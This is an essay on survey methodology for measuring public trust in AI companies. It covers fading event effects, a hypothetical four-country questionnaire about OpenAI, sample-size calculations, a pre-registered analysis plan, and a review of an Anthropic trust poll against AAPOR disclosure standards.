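An effect that fades can look very different depending on when pollsters measure it. Suppose that an event lowers trust by 6 points and that half of the remaining effect disappears every two weeks:

| Time since the event | Remaining fall in trust |
|---|---|
| Same day | 6 points |
| 2 weeks | 3 points |
| 4 weeks | 1.5 points |
| 8 weeks | 0.4 points |

If a pollster measures trust two weeks after a news event and finds a fall of 3 points, that could be a larger effect that is fading or a smaller one that is permanent. By eight weeks, the fading effect might have shrunk to 0.4 points, while the permanent one would still be 3. A second measurement then could distinguish them if the samples were large enough to detect the difference.

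The September polls are consistent with a short reaction. The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos result appeared two weeks after the resignation, and Quinnipiac published its unchanged result about a week later. But the two pollsters asked different questions, and chance could explain the difference between their results. Later results for the Reuters/Ipsos question would be more useful than a new poll with different wording.

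An unexpected-event comparison usually captures only the first days or weeks after the event, because it ends when the interviews do. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers have to question the same people again or repeat the survey with new ones. As time passes, other events also affect the results, which makes it harder to know what trust would have been without the first event.

In an experiment, researchers can survey both the group that read the story and the comparison group again after a month. If the gap in trust between them has shrunk, the effect may have faded, or the comparison group may have seen the same news. Asking everyone in the second survey whether they have heard the story helps to tell these explanations apart. The news probably spread if trust fell in the comparison group, and the effect probably faded if trust recovered among those who read the story.

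## A survey design worked through with numbers

The hypothetical study below measures how much people trust OpenAI, and researchers could substitute another company's name.

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Countries | Britain, France, Germany and the United States |
| Timing | One survey, or wave, in the same two weeks each year |
| Main result | The share of all adults who rate their trust in OpenAI at 6 or more out of 10 |
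| Respondents | 3,600 adults per country in each wave, from a probability sample |
| Repeat interviews | From the second wave on, half of the respondents took part the year before and half are new |
| Survey mode | Online everywhere, with tablets on loan to people who lack internet access |
| Invitations | A random fourteenth of the sample receives one each day |
| Weighting | By age, sex, education and region |

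### The questionnaire

Respondents answer ten questions in this order:

| | Question | Answers | Between waves | What is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | How much have you heard or read about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT? | A lot, a little, nothing at all | Fixed | Nothing |
| 2. General trust | How much do you trust OpenAI? | 0 to 10, don't know | Fixed | Nothing |
| 3. Competence | How able is OpenAI to keep its users' data secure? | 0 to 10, don't know | Fixed | Order of questions 3 to 5 |
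| 4. Benevolence | How much does OpenAI care about its users' privacy? | 0 to 10, don't know | Fixed | Order of questions 3 to 5 |
| 5. Integrity | How honest is OpenAI about what it does with users' data? | 0 to 10, don't know | Fixed | Order of questions 3 to 5 |
| 6. Named task | How much do you trust OpenAI to keep its users' data secure? | 0 to 10, don't know | Fixed | Nothing |
| 7. Comparison | How much do you trust large companies in general? | 0 to 10, don't know | Fixed | Order of questions 7 and 8 |
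| 8. Comparison | How much do you trust the national government? | 0 to 10, don't know | Fixed | Order of questions 7 and 8 |
| 9. Attention check | What is 3 plus 4? | A number | Changes | The two numbers |
| 10. Policy | Should the government make AI companies let independent inspectors test powerful models before release? | Should, should not, not sure | Fixed | Order of the first two answers |

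People who have heard nothing about OpenAI skip questions 2 to 6 but still count in the total. A random half of respondents then answer six more questions, the ones on criminal misuse and faulty AI from the section on competence and motives. Together, these questions and questions 3 to 5 give three questions each on competence, benevolence and integrity, which is enough for a factor analysis.

The trust questions use the scale and labels from the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust*. The attention check follows WFH Research's *May 2026 Questionnaire* (2026), which flags anyone who gets a simple addition wrong. The competence question avoids the absolute wording of *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which asked whether an AI's creators can control "all current and future versions" of it. A respondent could think a company highly competent and still answer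 no to that question.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) is a good model for randomising. Pew asked in random order about confidence in the government and in companies, always put "not sure" last, and recorded the order each person saw. Researchers need that record to check whether the order changed the answers.

"Fixed" also covers any introduction before a question. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025) defined AI before asking how much people had heard about it. The February 2026 version of the question had no definition, so the wording could explain part of any change in the answers. The OECD kept the same core questionnaire for its 2025 Trust Survey and added new questions. In this study, new questions go at the end, where they cannot affect answers to the first ten.

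### How many people to interview

The study should be able to detect a rise in trust from 20% to 23%. It uses a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of announcing a change when nothing has changed. It also aims for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For separate samples in the two years, the number of people needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

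Here p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.23. As MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Comparing Dependent Proportions* explains, 1.96 is the usual value for the 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power. The result is:

n = 7.85 × (0.1600 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,940

If a share f of the sample answers in both years, and their two answers have a correlation of ρ, the part in square brackets becomes smaller:

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2fρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

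Researchers then multiply n by the design effect, here assumed to be 1.5:

| Sample | People per wave | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 2,940 | 4,410 |
| Everyone returns, ρ = 0.6 | 1,180 | 1,770 |
| Everyone returns, ρ = 0.37 | 1,850 | 2,780 |
| Half return, ρ = 0.37 | 2,400 | 3,600 |

The lower correlation is more realistic for this study. Its main result divides people into those who answer 6 or more and everyone else, which discards information. If people's ratings from 0 to 10 correlate at 0.6 and follow a bell curve, the two-way split correlates at only about 0.37. The study therefore needs 3,600 people per country. It interviews 4,000 in each, or 16,000 across all four, to allow for removing 10% for careless answers.

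A design effect of 1.5 is reasonable but not cautious. *Topline findings* (2025), from Elon University's research centre Imagining the Digital Future, gives design effects of 1.33 and 1.40 for a survey of AI users. Pew's February 2026 survey had 5,119 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.4. But the margin of error in Gallup's 2025 business survey implies about 2.5, which would require about 7,200 people in each separate sample.

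#### Young adults

Detecting the same 3-point rise among adults under 30 takes just as many respondents from that age group, which means 2,940 per wave in separate samples, or 4,410 with the design effect. If a fifth of adults are under 30, each country's whole sample would have to be about 22,000 per wave. Using returning respondents would reduce that to 18,000.

With 3,600 people per country, about 720 would be under 30, enough to detect a rise from 20% to about 27%. Averaging the four countries would lower the smallest detectable rise to about 3.4 points. The study therefore publishes changes of less than about 7 points among young adults only as a four-country average.

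Testing four countries also increases the risk of a false alarm. Using a 1.25% significance level for each country would keep the overall risk at about 5% but would require 42% more people. Instead, the researchers register the average change across the four countries as their main test and treat national changes as secondary.

### The order of analysis

The researchers work through six steps and set the limits for each before they see the data:

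| Step | Result that forbids the next comparison | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data quality | The share of careless respondents differs by more than 4 points between two samples | Publish each sample's result separately, with and without suspect respondents |
| 2. Factor structure | The factor model does not fit in a country | Publish that country's answers question by question |
| 3. Invariance | Too many intercepts differ between countries or years | Compare years within a country if its intercepts are stable |
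| 4. Levels | New and returning respondents in the same wave differ by more than chance | Measure change using new respondents only |
| 5. Changes | Trust was already changing unusually fast before the event | Describe the trend without attributing it to the event |
| 6. Event effects | There is no comparison group from a year without a major event | Report a change after the event, not an effect of it |

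#### Data quality and factor structure

The 4-point limit in the first step follows from the main result. Someone who picks a number from 0 to 10 at random has a 45% chance of picking 6 or more. If true trust is 20%, a 4-point increase in the share of careless respondents raises measured trust by about 1 point, a third of the change the study is designed to detect.

The rules for removing people must be the same everywhere, because different rules can lead to very different numbers of removals. Lai and colleagues removed 73 of 200 pilot responses for failing attention checks. Pew checked its February 2026 survey for people who left many questions blank or always chose the first or last answer, and removed only seven (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Methodology*, 2026). The difference in checks could explain this gap as much as any difference between the respondents.

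For the factor model, the limits are a CFI of at least 0.95, an RMSEA of at most 0.08 and an SRMR of at most 0.10. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) shows why researchers should choose these limits in advance. It reanalyses a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions about whether scientists are trustworthy. The number of places that met the requirements ranged from 24 to 56, depending on how strict the CFI limit was and whether the analysis used survey weights.

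If competence and motives fail the Fornell–Larcker test, the researchers publish one combined score. The same rule applies to benevolence and integrity, which Liu and colleagues had to merge.

#### Invariance and levels

In the third step, the researchers apply Chen's limits. If a few loadings or intercepts differ, they can use partial invariance as long as each factor keeps at least two comparable questions. If the loadings fail too, they also give up comparing how trust relates to support for inspections.

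Yang and Ma found equal loadings but unequal intercepts. They then tried alignment, which gave acceptable results for benevolence and openness but not for the other two qualities in the survey. Compared with the original ranking, 62 of the 68 places moved, typically by three positions and in one case by 15. Dropping half of the original questions contributed more to this change than alignment did. When Yang and Ma scored the same six questions with and without alignment, only 36 places moved, typically by one position.

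The test cannot cover general trust because only one question measures it. The researchers therefore call one country more trusting than another only if it also scores higher on both competence and motives, or on the combined score if they had to merge the two.

For a result of 20%, the margin of error is 1.6 points for one country and 2.3 points for the difference between two. The researchers do not rank countries whose results differ by less than 2.3 points. If ratings of OpenAI and of large companies correlate at 0.8 or more, they describe the result as trust in business. Answers to a confidence question correlated about that strongly when the same people answered it twice.

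#### Changes and event effects

Before measuring change, the researchers compare the 1,800 new respondents with the 1,800 returning ones. A gap of more than about 3.2 points suggests that dropout or repeated interviewing has affected the answers. They also publish the change in trust in large companies alongside the change for OpenAI.

### A plan for interviewing again after a major event

Each year, the researchers ask 2,400 of the 3,600 respondents in each country to take part again, and expect 75% to do so. They keep the other 1,200 in reserve to interview after a major event. From the second wave on, they choose this reserve at random from people who have answered at least twice, so they can check whether trust was already changing before the event.

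They register this plan before the first wave:

1. An event is major if an AI company's conduct or safety is the lead story on the same day in at least three of five chosen news outlets, in at least two of the four countries. Someone outside the research team applies this rule.
2. Only the first major event after each wave counts, so the researchers cannot wait for one that produces a striking result.
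3. They interview the reserve within two weeks of the event and again after eight weeks, using the same ten questions. At the end, they ask whether people have heard the news.
4. In the first year without a major event, they interview the reserve anyway, on a date chosen at random. This shows how much answers change in an ordinary year.
5. The main result is the change in general trust after the event, minus the change in the ordinary year.
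6. They use attention checks from the earlier wave to decide whom to exclude.
7. They publish the result even if trust has not changed.

If 900 reserve members per country answer in each of the two years, the study can detect an effect of about 7 points in one country, or 4 points on average across all four. It would miss smaller effects more than the planned 20% of the time.

If an event happens during the two weeks of a regular wave, the researchers need a different comparison. They invite a random part of the sample each day, so they can compare people invited before the event with people invited after it. Grouping people by the date they were invited, rather than the date they answered, avoids comparing keen respondents with reluctant ones. It also makes the effect look slightly smaller, because some people invited before the event will answer after it.

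### What a published figure must disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters, sets rules on what researchers must publish about their methods. It revised them in 2026, partly because of the growing use of AI in research, according to AAPOR (2026). AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* lists twelve items that researchers must disclose when they release their results. The table compares them with the announcement and appendix in which Anthropic published its 15% figure for trust in AI companies:

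| What AAPOR requires | Disclosed? | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Type of research | Yes | An online survey |
| 2. Sponsor and researchers | Yes | Anthropic, with interviews by YouGov |
| 3. Exact questions, answers and relevant context | No | Only a paraphrase of the trust question |
| 4. Population | Yes | Internet users aged 16 and over in the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico |
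| 5. Sampling and recruitment | Partly | The panel and quotas, but not whether people received payment or an explicit statement that the sample was non-probability |
| 6. Survey mode and languages | Partly | The mode, but no languages |
| 7. Dates | Yes | 1 November to 11 December 2025 |
| 8. Sample size and precision | Partly | 51,993 people and a margin of 0.6 points, without the explanation that AAPOR requires |
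| 9. Weighting | Partly | The traits and the source of the population figures, but not the method of calculation |
| 10. Data processing and quality checks | No | Nothing on attention checks, speeding or duplicate accounts |
| 11. Statement of limitations | No | A note that the survey describes opinion in late 2025, but nothing on unmeasured error |
| 12. Use of AI in the research | Unclear | No statement either way |

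Anthropic published its results in June 2026, the same month AAPOR issued its revision. Using the previous version would change little, because its checklist already had the first eleven headings. The twelfth applies only if the researchers used AI to collect or process the data.

The most serious omission is the wording of the trust question. Without it, readers cannot tell which answers Anthropic counted as trust, and they cannot repeat the question in their own surveys. The missing languages matter in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish.

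Anthropic's 0.6-point margin of error could mislead readers because the sample comes from an opt-in panel. AAPOR allows pollsters to report a measure of precision for such a sample only if they describe the statistical model behind it and how they checked the model's assumptions. A simple random sample of 51,993 people would have a margin of about 0.4 points, so Anthropic's figure probably includes an allowance for weighting, but not for differences in trust between panel members and the public.

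Pew's account of its February 2026 survey fills most of these gaps. It reports the payments ($5 to $15), languages (English and Spanish), response rates, quality checks and weighting steps. Pew published the questions separately.

AAPOR requires researchers to provide seven more items within 30 days of a request. One is the number of people in any subgroup with a published result. Readers would need this number to judge the fall in trust that Gallup reported among young adults. Anthropic gives it for its heaviest AI users (2,717).
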